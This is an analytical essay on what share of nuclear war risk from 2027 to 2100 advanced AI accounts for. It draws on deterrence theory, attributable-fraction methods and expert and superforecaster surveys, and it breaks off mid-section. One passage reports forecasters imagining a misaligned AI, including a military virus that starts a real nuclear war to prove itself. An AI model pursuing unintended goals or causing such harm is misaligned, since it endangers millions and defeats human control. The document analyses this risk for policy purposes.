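# How much of this century's nuclear war risk runs through advanced AI

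## Nuclear deterrence and the ways it can fail

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the chance of nuclear war between 2027 and 2100 by affecting how states detect attacks, how fast they fight and how safe they believe their own weapons are. How much of the total risk runs through AI is an open question. Most governments and funders treat nuclear security and AI safety as separate fields. If AI accounts for a large part of the nuclear danger, work in one field is partly work in the other, whereas if it accounts for little, the older causes of nuclear war deserve as much attention as they would have had anyway.

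### How deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by convincing it that the consequences would be too severe or success too unlikely. Between nuclear powers it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have it, striking first is suicidal for either. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side is willing to run the greater risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over anything that Russian leaders regard as vital.

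The number of warheads therefore matters less than how many would survive an attack. Some states, including the United States, protect their warheads by spreading them across submarines, land-based missiles and aircraft, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Submarines are the hardest to find, since seawater blocks radar almost completely and the boats can stay submerged for months. Land-based missiles sit either in hardened silos, whose positions an enemy can learn in peacetime, or on large trucks that move around and hide. Russia and China have such trucks, but the United States does not, because the public would not accept them. Aircraft are the slowest of the three and normally the most exposed. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their nuclear weapons into storage, although crews could load hundreds of the weapons within days or weeks, according to the Federation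 of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. To remove a rival's second-strike capability this way, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of these targets at once, because a single surviving submarine could devastate a country. Lalwani names two alternatives, which are cutting the networks that carry launch orders and building missile defenses strong enough to stop retaliation. In practice the methods reinforce one another. For example, missile defenses that a full salvo would overwhelm might stop the few missiles left after a counterforce strike.

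Counterforce weapons can make nuclear war more likely even if no one fires them. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how. In a crisis, a state that thinks its forces are vulnerable has a reason to launch before it loses them. Its rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to act quickly as well. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the large and varied arsenals of technologically advanced states to stay survivable in the near term, but they are less sure about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

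Warheads that survive an attack are useless unless a launch order reaches them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures with which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a launch. It must be able to deliver a valid order during an attack and prevent any launch without one, and these two requirements are in tension. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader decides whether to launch, while in China the decision may need the approval of a collective body.

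### Launch on warning

A state that doubts whether its missiles or its NC3 would survive an attack can plan to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an incoming attack, before it lands. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reconstructs the American procedure from unclassified accounts, many of them from the 1980s and 1990s. It starts when one sensor system, such as a satellite detecting the heat of a rocket plume, reports a possible launch. Operators confer and investigate. If a second system, such as radar, corroborates the report, a threat assessment conference follows. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, then judges how far to trust the evidence. If its confidence is high, it calls a missile attack conference and briefs the president and the secretary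 of defense, who must decide whether to fire.

They would have very little time to decide. Barrett and his co-authors put it at up to half an hour for an intercontinental missile, in an optimistic case. For a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, it is effectively zero.

A government can act on a warning from one type of sensor, either satellites or radar, or wait for both to confirm it. Waiting filters out more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues' model assumes that the United States and Russia wait for both in calm periods but rely on one during a crisis. Analysts disagree about what the two governments actually do, and defense planners may maintain this uncertainty on purpose to complicate an enemy's plans. If the assumption is right, protection against false alarms is weakest during a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe a warning.

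Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India have usually stored their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China's practice is changing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes work on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center in three to four minutes, and large ground radars can then check the warning. The department believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose. These judgments come from a rival's military, which qualifies most of them with "probably" or "likely".

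### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Barrett and his co-authors distinguish three routes to nuclear war. In a deliberate first attack, a state chooses to strike based on accurate information about its situation. In an inadvertent attack, a state wrongly believes that an enemy has attacked it and fires its nuclear weapons in response. In an accidental or unauthorized launch, safeguards or procedures fail, and a weapon is launched or explodes without a decision by the state's leaders.

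Some cases do not fit neatly into any one of the three routes. Leaders who fire first because they wrongly expect an attack within hours are acting on false information, but they do not think the attack has begun. Brinkmanship draws on all three routes, since a government that deliberately lets a crisis grow dangerous is exploiting the chance of a launch that nobody wants.

Researchers also define "inadvertent" differently. Chernavskikh and Palayer call escalation inadvertent when a state did not foresee that its actions would cause it, usually because it crossed a line that mattered to its rival. For example, one side might use a cyberattack to disable a space system that serves the other's conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were the target. Barrett and his co-authors call the resulting war inadvertent only if the victim believes that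 an attack calling for nuclear retaliation is already under way. If the victim understands the situation and fires anyway, they call the use deliberate, even if neither side wanted it. This narrower definition suits questions about warning systems because it covers only the wars that correct information would have prevented. The overlap of nuclear and conventional forces matters under either definition, and SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts it among the most destabilizing developments in current arsenals.

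Weather, wild animals and a faulty computer chip have all set off false warnings of attack. One of the best-known false alarms came on 9 November 1979, when NORAD computers showed a full-scale Soviet missile strike. American missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which the president could direct a war took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles and leaders decided against retaliation. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that radar showed nothing either.

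The Union of Concerned Scientists blames the error on a technician who put a training tape into a working NORAD computer, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which introduces declassified documents on the episode, attributes it to routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, the error began inside a computer, and sensors that did not depend on that computer exposed it.

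The danger of such an alarm depends on when it comes. In their main case, Barrett and his co-authors allow some chance that leaders would launch on a false warning even in calm times. They also test a case in which that is essentially impossible, so that only a false alarm during a crisis can start a war. If the several earlier analysts who assumed this were right, anything that makes crises more frequent or longer raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, even when the warning systems get no worse.

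### The nuclear setting in late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were mounted on ballistic missiles and on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads faster than new ones enter service, and SIPRI expects this trend to reverse.

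New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. The two countries now have no binding cap for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its missiles and bombers to the maximum. It considers that highly unlikely, though smaller increases could come quickly. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Donald Trump turned him down, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

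China's stockpile has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 600, but Kristensen and Korda also produce SIPRI's estimates, so this figure is not independent of SIPRI's 620. The Pentagon's count, in the low 600s through 2024, is a better check. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

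Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it fears for its second-strike capability, though some officials in Washington think it is seeking parity. China's older force could hit Soviet cities but could barely reach the United States, which Beijing came to see as its main adversary after 2011. American counterforce weapons and missile defenses then put even a modest retaliation in doubt. If Zhang is right, the final size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on what the United States builds, including the planned Golden Dome missile shield.

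Diplomacy has not kept up with nuclear risks. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an outcome document. On 19 November, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that the conditions for formal disarmament talks did not yet exist.

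The danger also extends beyond the three largest powers. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

### Where AI enters

Some links between AI and nuclear war don't require transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and militaries on the scale of the industrial revolution. Militaries are already adding AI tools to conventional forces and to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in pursuit of what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage", as Kimball describes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). A flawed program that sorts warning data could contribute to a war this year, but a lasting shift in the balance of power between states would probably require transformative AI.

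Public debate tends to start from the image of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitments against it. Most of the ways in which AI could raise the risk leave a human being in charge of the decision and change what that person sees, fears or has time to consider:

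- AI in early warning, intelligence and NC3 could give leaders a false picture of an attack, or options that they trust more than they should.
- AI could speed up conventional fighting until commanders have too little time to tell a limited strike from the start of a nuclear one.
- AI that helps to locate submarines and mobile missiles could make a counterforce attack look feasible.
- Fear of a rival's future AI could push a state to build more warheads or adopt launch on warning, whether or not that AI ever works.
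- A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead through AI could choose a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later.
- Sabotage or bombing of a rival's AI project could start a war that turns nuclear.

AI could also lower the risk, for instance by exposing a false alarm sooner or by helping states to verify an arms control agreement.

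## What it means for AI to account for a share of nuclear risk

A claim that AI accounts for a fifth of nuclear risk is a comparison between a world with advanced AI and a world without it. Two analysts who agree on every fact about weapons and software could still give very different fractions, because they imagine the world without advanced AI differently or attribute different wars to AI.

### Direct risks and risk factors

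In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two kinds of existential risk to humanity's long-term potential. Direct risks, such as an asteroid impact, could destroy that potential themselves, while risk factors make some other catastrophe more likely. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains that a risk factor can be measured by imagining a button that removes it from the coming century and asking how far the total risk would fall.

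Ord's own example is war between great powers. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that ruling out great-power war would remove a tenth of that, or roughly one in 60. But he put the risk of existential catastrophe through nuclear war at only one in 1,000. Most of the risk he attributes to great-power war must therefore come through other dangers, such as engineered pandemics (one in 30) and AI (one in ten), because rivalry makes it harder for states to cooperate against them. The AI figure combines a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future.

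Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which kills through lung cancer and other diseases. AI adds to the risk of nuclear war in a similar way, and it is also a direct risk. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* treats this sort of overlap as a reason to doubt that direct risks and risk factors differ much. That doubt barely affects the measurement, because the button test works equally well for both.

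Ord's fractions do not apply to nuclear catastrophe. They concern the permanent loss of humanity's potential, whereas a war that killed 10 million people would leave most of the world alive. Ord also warned that the concept of a risk factor is easy to abuse, because people can relabel almost any worthwhile cause as one and continue what they were already doing. Estimating the effect explicitly makes this harder.

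### The attributable share

Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to measure how much of a population's disease risk smoking or obesity accounts for. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines it as the average risk in a population minus the risk among people without the exposure, divided by the average risk. Similarly, AI's share of nuclear risk is the risk with advanced AI minus the risk without it, divided by the risk with it. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 were 10% with advanced AI and 8% without it, AI's share would be 20%.

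Nobody knows whether transformative AI will arrive, so the "with" figure is an average over two kinds of future. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives, R₁ the nuclear risk if it does and R₀ the risk if it does not. The relative risk, RR, is R₁/R₀. The overall risk is then

R = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀ = R₀[1 + p(RR − 1)]

Taking transformative AI away lowers the risk to R₀ in every future, so

share = (R − R₀)/R = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

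The baseline risk R₀ cancels out, so an analyst can estimate AI's share without knowing how likely nuclear war is. With a 60% chance of transformative AI and a relative risk of 1.5, the share is 0.3/1.3, or 23%.

One of Ord's examples shows that a large share of a risk can still be a small amount of risk. He considers a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that would make some other catastrophe ten times as likely. The formula attributes 31% of the risk of that catastrophe to extreme climate change. But if the catastrophe is extinction from a natural pandemic, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000, the added risk is less than one in 20,000.

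Both *p* and RR matter, but published ratings often supply only one. Aird and Aldred's *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* rates advances in AI capabilities "medium/high" for importance. That rating assumes that the advances happen, and the paper scores their likelihood separately, so the importance rating is a rough judgment about RR.

### Wars that AI takes part in, causes and prevents

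Imagine 1,000 versions of the century with advanced AI, of which 100 include a nuclear war. Militaries use AI for almost everything, so it plays some part in 90 of the 100 wars. Of those 90, 60 would have happened without AI and 30 would not. In 20 of the 900 versions without a nuclear war, AI prevents one by exposing a false alarm or helping to settle a crisis.

In this example, AI is involved in 90% of the wars. Its gross share, which counts only the ways AI raises the risk, is 30%. Without AI there would have been 90 wars instead of 100, so its net share is 10%. All three figures describe the same set of futures, and a headline could truthfully use any of them.

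Involvement is the easiest to observe and the least informative. After a real war, investigators could probably establish that an AI system had processed the warning data, but they would find it much harder to establish what the leaders would have done without it. Levine reports that the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins drew a related distinction between cases that an exposure helped cause and excess cases, which would not have occurred without it. The attributable fraction counts only the excess cases, so it usually falls well short of the share of cases that the exposure helped cause.

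Timing accounts for part of the gap. Suppose an AI error starts a nuclear war in 2061, and without it a border dispute would have started one in 2063. AI caused the war, but the century would have had a nuclear war anyway. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) makes the same point about deaths: everyone dies once, so a hazard can only bring a death forward. Nuclear war is not inevitable, but any estimate of its risk up to a fixed date ignores changes in timing before that date.

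Much of the literature leans toward the gross share. Aird and Aldred list developments that could increase nuclear risk. They mostly leave aside how the same developments could reduce it, and they take no position on the net effect. That is a reasonable way to look for hazards, but adding up such a list can't show whether AI makes nuclear war more likely overall. One team in the tournament that Hadshar describes thought AI might make nuclear first strikes more feasible, less feasible or neither.

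The net share can be negative, so an analyst who is unsure of AI's effect has to average the possible risks before calculating the share. Averaging the shares instead can give the wrong sign. Suppose the risk without AI is 1%, and the analyst thinks AI is equally likely to double it or halve it. The expected risk with AI is the average of 2% and 0.5%, or 1.25%. AI adds 0.25 percentage points of that, so its share is 20%. But AI's share is 50% if it doubles the risk and −100% if it halves the risk, and the average of those shares is −25%, which would wrongly imply that AI lowers the expected risk.

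### What the world without advanced AI contains

A world with no AI is hard to define because the history of military automation has no obvious point where AI begins. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, trace self-guiding weapons back to the acoustic homing torpedoes of the Second World War. Cold War analysts discussed using AI to manage nuclear command and control, and in the first Gulf War the American military used an automated tool to plan its logistics.

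A very broad definition of AI also makes its share of nuclear risk meaninglessly large. In Levine's extreme example, a researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report an attributable fraction of 100%. If "AI" covered every program that sorts sensor data, nearly any future nuclear war would involve it.

The alternative baseline is a world where AI stays at its late-2026 level. The general formula in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* allows for this because it compares actual exposure with a baseline the analyst chooses, which need not be zero. Suppose nuclear risk is 1 in a world with no AI, 1.1 with today's AI and 1.6 with transformative AI. If there is a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives, and AI otherwise stays as it is, the expected risk is 1.4. AI's share is then 0.4/1.4, or 29%, compared with a world without AI, and 0.3/1.4, or 21%,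 compared with the frozen world. The second share would be the larger one if today's AI were already making nuclear war less likely.

The choice affects some channels much more than others. In a frozen world, militaries could still spend decades installing 2026 software in their warning systems, so many of the resulting errors would occur in both worlds and would not count in the comparison. A shift in the balance of power that depends on transformative AI counts in full under either choice.

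How the freeze comes about also matters. Levine argues that an attributable fraction means little as a measure of preventable harm until someone specifies an intervention that would remove the cause. Dieting and liposuction both reduce obesity, for example, but they would not save the same number of lives. Likewise, a treaty between the United States and China could halt AI, as could a war over Taiwan that wrecked the chip supply, but neither would isolate AI's effect on nuclear risk. The treaty would probably ease the two countries' rivalry in other areas too, and the war would itself be a nuclear danger.

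The comparison also has to cover what governments believe about AI. If AI progress stopped but nobody realized it, states would keep building warheads out of fear of a rival's next AI system. That fear counts as an effect of AI only if the comparison world leaves it out.

For the years 2027 to 2100, the most useful comparison is a world in which AI research reaches a technical dead end at its late-2026 level and every government soon knows it. This comparison focuses on the effect of future advances, which policy can still influence. It is imperfect because a sudden end to AI progress would hurt economies that have invested heavily in it, which could itself change the risk of nuclear war.

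### Why the shares of separate channels do not add up

Suppose AI raises nuclear risk through four channels, each of which multiplies it by 1.2. Together they multiply it by 1.2⁴, or 2.07, so their joint share of the risk is 1.07/2.07, or 52%. Removing any one channel alone cuts the risk by 16.7%. Adding up those four cuts gives 67%, which is more than the joint share of 52%.

The excess comes from counting the same wars more than once. When the channels multiply one another, some wars require two or more of them, such as a fast-moving conventional conflict and a misleading warning. Removing either would prevent the war, so it counts fully toward both. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* gives a medical example in which removing either hepatitis C or smoking would prevent 60% of deaths, and removing both would prevent 80%.

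If someone removes the four channels one after another, the cuts do add up, but each is smaller than the one before:

| Channels removed | Risk, where 1 = no AI channels | Further cut, as a share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.07 | – |
| One | 1.73 | 17% |
| Two | 1.44 | 14% |
| Three | 1.20 | 12% |
| All four | 1.00 | 10% |

The same channel accounts for 17% of the risk if it is removed first and 10% if it is removed last. Erren and Morfeld recommend a method from the statisticians Eide and Gefeller that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of removal. Here that gives each channel 13%, and the four add up to the joint 52%. The average divides responsibility fairly, but it doesn't predict how much removing one channel would reduce the risk. For a government that can fix only its warning systems, the relevant figure is 17%.

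Erren and Morfeld also give an example in which the shares don't add up even though no one has both exposures. One exposure affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and another affects a different 30% and triples theirs. Applying the standard formula to each separately gives 17% and 37.5%, a total of 54%, but the true joint share is 44%. The formula is misused here because each calculation leaves the other exposure out of the total risk. Dividing by the full total instead gives 11% and 33%, which add up to the joint share. Anyone who estimates AI's channels one at a time can make the same mistake.

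The shares of separate channels can also sum to less than the total risk. If a vulnerable submarine fleet and a vulnerable missile force would each be enough to push a nervous government into launching first, fixing only one would not prevent the launch. Each channel's share of the resulting wars is therefore zero, although the two together account for all of them.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

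The share formula requires a causal relative risk, which forecasters usually don't supply. According to Hadshar, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% overall, and at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The question defined artificial general intelligence roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor. The second figure is 4.4 times the first, but this ratio is not the relative risk, because the first figure includes futures in which such AI arrives. If *k* is the ratio of the conditional forecast to the overall one, the share is p(k − 1)/(1 − p).

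Under this version, one person could consistently hold both of those forecasts only by giving the AI in question at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. The forecasters need not have contradicted themselves, because the published figures are group medians and the two questions described extinction differently.

A correct ratio can still mislead, because nuclear war also affects whether AI arrives. Suppose AI has no effect on nuclear risk, and the chance of nuclear war this century is 10%, half of it before 2060 and half after. Suppose also that transformative AI would arrive in 2060 in 60% of futures if no nuclear war destroyed the industry first. Transformative AI then arrives in 57% of futures. Nuclear war occurs in 5% of those futures and 16% of the rest. A forecaster who correctly reported these two numbers would seem to show that transformative AI cuts nuclear risk by two thirds.

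Other factors have the opposite effect. A bitter rivalry between Washington and Beijing could lead both governments to spend more on AI and make war between them more likely. Wars would then be more common in futures with advanced AI, even if AI caused none of them.

Epidemiologists call this second problem confounding. Levine's definition uses the risk among people who were unexposed, while *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* uses the risk the whole population would have had if nobody had been exposed. These risks can differ when the exposed and unexposed groups differ in other ways. Erren and Morfeld cite work that found errors of around 20% from applying the simple formula to confounded medical data. Medical researchers can adjust for age and sex across thousands of patients, but nobody has a comparable sample of nuclear wars.

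Ord makes the same distinction for climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*. Emissions cuts lowered the danger, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive than scientists had feared showed that the danger had been lower all along. The arrival of transformative AI in 2060 would similarly be evidence that nuclear risk had been lower, since it would show that no war had destroyed the chip industry by then. To estimate AI's causal effect, a survey would have to describe an intervention, for instance by asking how the chance of nuclear war would change if AI research hit a technical dead end in 2027.

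### Nuclear risk, AI risk or both

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might start a nuclear war, which an analyst could count as nuclear risk, AI risk or both. The tournament's forecasters named nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test by starting a simulated nuclear war and then decides to prove itself by starting a real one. Another team worried about overconfident militaries using AI in strategic planning, in which case people would start the war after getting bad advice from the AI.

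The organizers also asked about nuclear catastrophe, so anyone who adds the AI and nuclear forecasts may count such wars twice. The organizers avoided this by asking about the total risk separately. Anyone adding the separate forecasts can correct for it by subtracting the overlap. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5%, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe 8% and the chance of a single event that is both 2%, the chance of at least one would be 11%. This assumes that the two never occur as separate events in the same future.

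The overlap also limits what nuclear measures can achieve. An AI that set out to kill people but could not launch nuclear missiles might use a pathogen instead. Securing the missiles would then prevent a nuclear catastrophe without saving many lives. By contrast, if a faulty warning system misleads a president who wants to avoid war, preventing the launch probably saves everyone it would have killed.

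Maas and colleagues distinguish military AI that could cause a global catastrophe directly, such as swarms of autonomous weapons, from AI that makes nuclear escalation more likely, and they consider the second the greater danger. An estimate of nuclear risk should include every nuclear catastrophe, whoever or whatever starts it. Nuclear wars that a misaligned AI starts deliberately are part of AI's gross share, but the estimate should list them separately so that anyone who has already counted them as AI risk can subtract them.

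## Forecasts of nuclear war and of AI's effect on it

Several research groups have asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely nuclear war is, and a few have also asked about AI. None asked directly what share of nuclear risk would disappear if AI stopped advancing. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study, in which participants estimated how much one AI policy would reduce nuclear risk, and a 2026 panel, which produced figures for AI's share of global catastrophes of all kinds.

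### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, conducted it jointly with Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk. Each expert had at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires between March and August 2024. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

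The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. A separate sample of 401 members of the public had a median of 10%.

Participants with high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technologies and the decay of arms control. Those with low forecasts stressed that deterrence has held since 1945, and some argued that killing 10 million people would take a large attack on major cities. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across the other rivalries too. The 12 experts who had picked the United States and China as their specialty gave that pair a median 15% chance of being the main cause, and the other 98 gave it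 10%. If they are right, any effect of AI that is limited to the United States and China cannot account for much of the total risk.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction forecasts that Hadshar describes, looked further ahead and set a much higher threshold. It asked about nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. Participants debated in teams and then gave final forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes as medians:

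| Group (number of people) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear experts (13) | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| General existential-risk experts (15) | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% |
| Experts in other fields (45) | 1.4% | 4% | 8% |
| Public survey of college graduates (478) | 4% | 6% | 10% |

The superforecasters' answers in the two studies are hard to reconcile. In 2022 they put the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1.83%. In 2024 they put the chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045 at only 1%, even though any war that kills a tenth of humanity also meets that threshold. Five extra years cannot explain the difference. The samples were different, and the 2022 tournament began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that such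 medians could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters in both studies, and it is not obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, which is little evidence of how well they can forecast to 2045, let alone 2100. There is also little evidence of how accurate the experts are. Williams and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but there was an 80% chance of that outcome even if the experts' estimate was correct.

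The 2024 participants also guessed the median expert's answer. The median forecast of nuclear catastrophe was 25% among the third of experts who guessed least accurately and 2% among the third who guessed most accurately. The highest forecasts therefore came largely from experts who misjudged their colleagues' opinions, which is a mild reason to discount those forecasts.

The tournament teams disagreed about questions that more data on AI would not settle: whether the base rate of nuclear catastrophe is zero, how much weight the close calls of the Cold War deserve, and whether a nuclear war would darken the sky enough to cause famine. One team noted that the choice of base rate alone could change the answer by a factor of ten.

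The tournament figures also imply a hazard rate, the probability of the event in a given year if it has not yet happened. For the nuclear experts, it is about 0.12% a year until 2050 and 0.10% a year afterwards. For superforecasters, it falls from about 0.07% to 0.04%. Neither group's medians show a jump at any point when transformative AI might arrive. Forecasters may have expected AI to make little difference, expected it to raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others, or simply extended a base rate to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among the questions participants were uncertain about.

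### A policy on AI in nuclear command

One of the six general policies in the 2024 study's second questionnaire was about AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI models in NC3, and would agree to keep high-risk models out of it for the time being. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 4% to 40%. No one in either group expected the policy to raise the risk, but 22% of experts and 14% of superforecasters expected no effect.

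Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the policy's own effects. A forecaster who thought such an agreement would be a sign of warmer relations had to leave the effect of those warmer relations out of the forecast. The answers therefore avoid the confounding that distorts most conditional forecasts, and they come closer than any others in these surveys to a causal estimate of AI's effect on nuclear war.

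The experts' answer implies that AI accounts for at least 20% of the risk if all of the policy's benefit comes from reducing the danger from AI. The policy would cover only high-risk models in NC3, in five of the nine nuclear states, so AI's full contribution should be larger than the part the policy removes. But the policy might also reduce risk in ways unrelated to AI, since working together on nuclear safety might help five rival governments understand one another better.

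People also tend to give some credit to any sensible-sounding measure they are asked about. The median expert expected a 10% reduction from having every nuclear state ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, and 9% from a treaty to stop producing material for warheads. A 20% reduction is still about double those figures, so experts seemed to regard AI in NC3 as a larger problem than those either treaty addresses.

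The figure is also closer to a gross share than a net one, because a moratorium on high-risk models would still let militaries use AI that makes warnings more accurate. It covers the period to 2045, not 2100, and it compares the policy with the AI that participants expected in NC3, including systems that already exist. Some of those systems would remain if AI progress stopped in late 2026.

Multiplying the published medians gives unreliable results. A 20% cut in a 5% risk would be one percentage point, but the experts' median estimate of the absolute reduction was half a point. Multiplying the experts' median effects for all six policies gives 0.35, whereas their median for the six together was 0.5, which suggests that the policies would prevent some of the same wars. For superforecasters, the product is 0.64 and the median for the six together is 0.58, which is evidence against such overlap.

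### Submarines and mistaken launches

The first questionnaire asked participants how events that might happen by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2045. One event concerned missile submarines, which AI could make easier to find. The median participant's forecast did not change in response to that event.

The wording of the question explains part of that result. The question was whether most of a panel of experts would agree in 2030 that the Chinese, Russian or American submarine fleet had become "significantly less reliable for second strike assurance" since January 2024 because of better detection or tracking. A 25% drop in American experts' confidence would count, but a 5% drop would not. Expected future losses of reliability and advances in detection that the navies had already countered would not count either. The question did not name AI as the cause, and its background notes listed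 drones, quantum sensors, denser sensor networks and better acoustics.

A submarine fleet that has become somewhat less reliable can still retaliate. The answer is therefore weak evidence about whether a rival could track nearly every submarine at once, as a counterforce attack would require. It is even weaker evidence about the decades after 2030.

The median can also stay unchanged when the average effect is large. Suppose 40% of forecasters think detectable submarines would double the risk and 60% see no effect. The median multiplier is then 1, but the average is 1.4. Williams and colleagues report that many participants thought the submarine question mattered but disagreed about the direction of the effect. The unchanged median is evidence against a consensus that submarine detection is dangerous, but it does not show that the danger is small.

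One question relevant to AI in early warning asked about an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030, in which a state fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Experts and superforecasters both said that it would triple their forecast of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert gave such a detonation a 1.3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.1%, a 13-fold gap, compared with a fivefold gap on nuclear catastrophe in general. An estimate of how much risk AI adds through false warnings will depend heavily on which group is right.

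Combining these answers shows again how poorly medians fit together. If one expert had given all the median answers, futures with an inadvertent detonation by 2030 would contain about 4% of the catastrophe risk to 2045 (a 1.3% chance of an event that triples the risk). Futures with a deliberate detonation would contain another 4% (a 1% chance of an event that quadruples the risk), and those with an accidental one about 1%. Yet if the risk were spread evenly over time, more than a quarter of it would fall before 2030, and all of those catastrophes would require a detonation. Either experts expected most of the danger to come later, or the median answers to separate questions do not describe any one person's view.

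### What the Taiwan forecasts imply

The Taiwan forecasts show how to turn a conditional forecast into a share of risk, and how unreliable the result can be. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. The median expert's forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, assuming an invasion, was 2.3 times the overall forecast.

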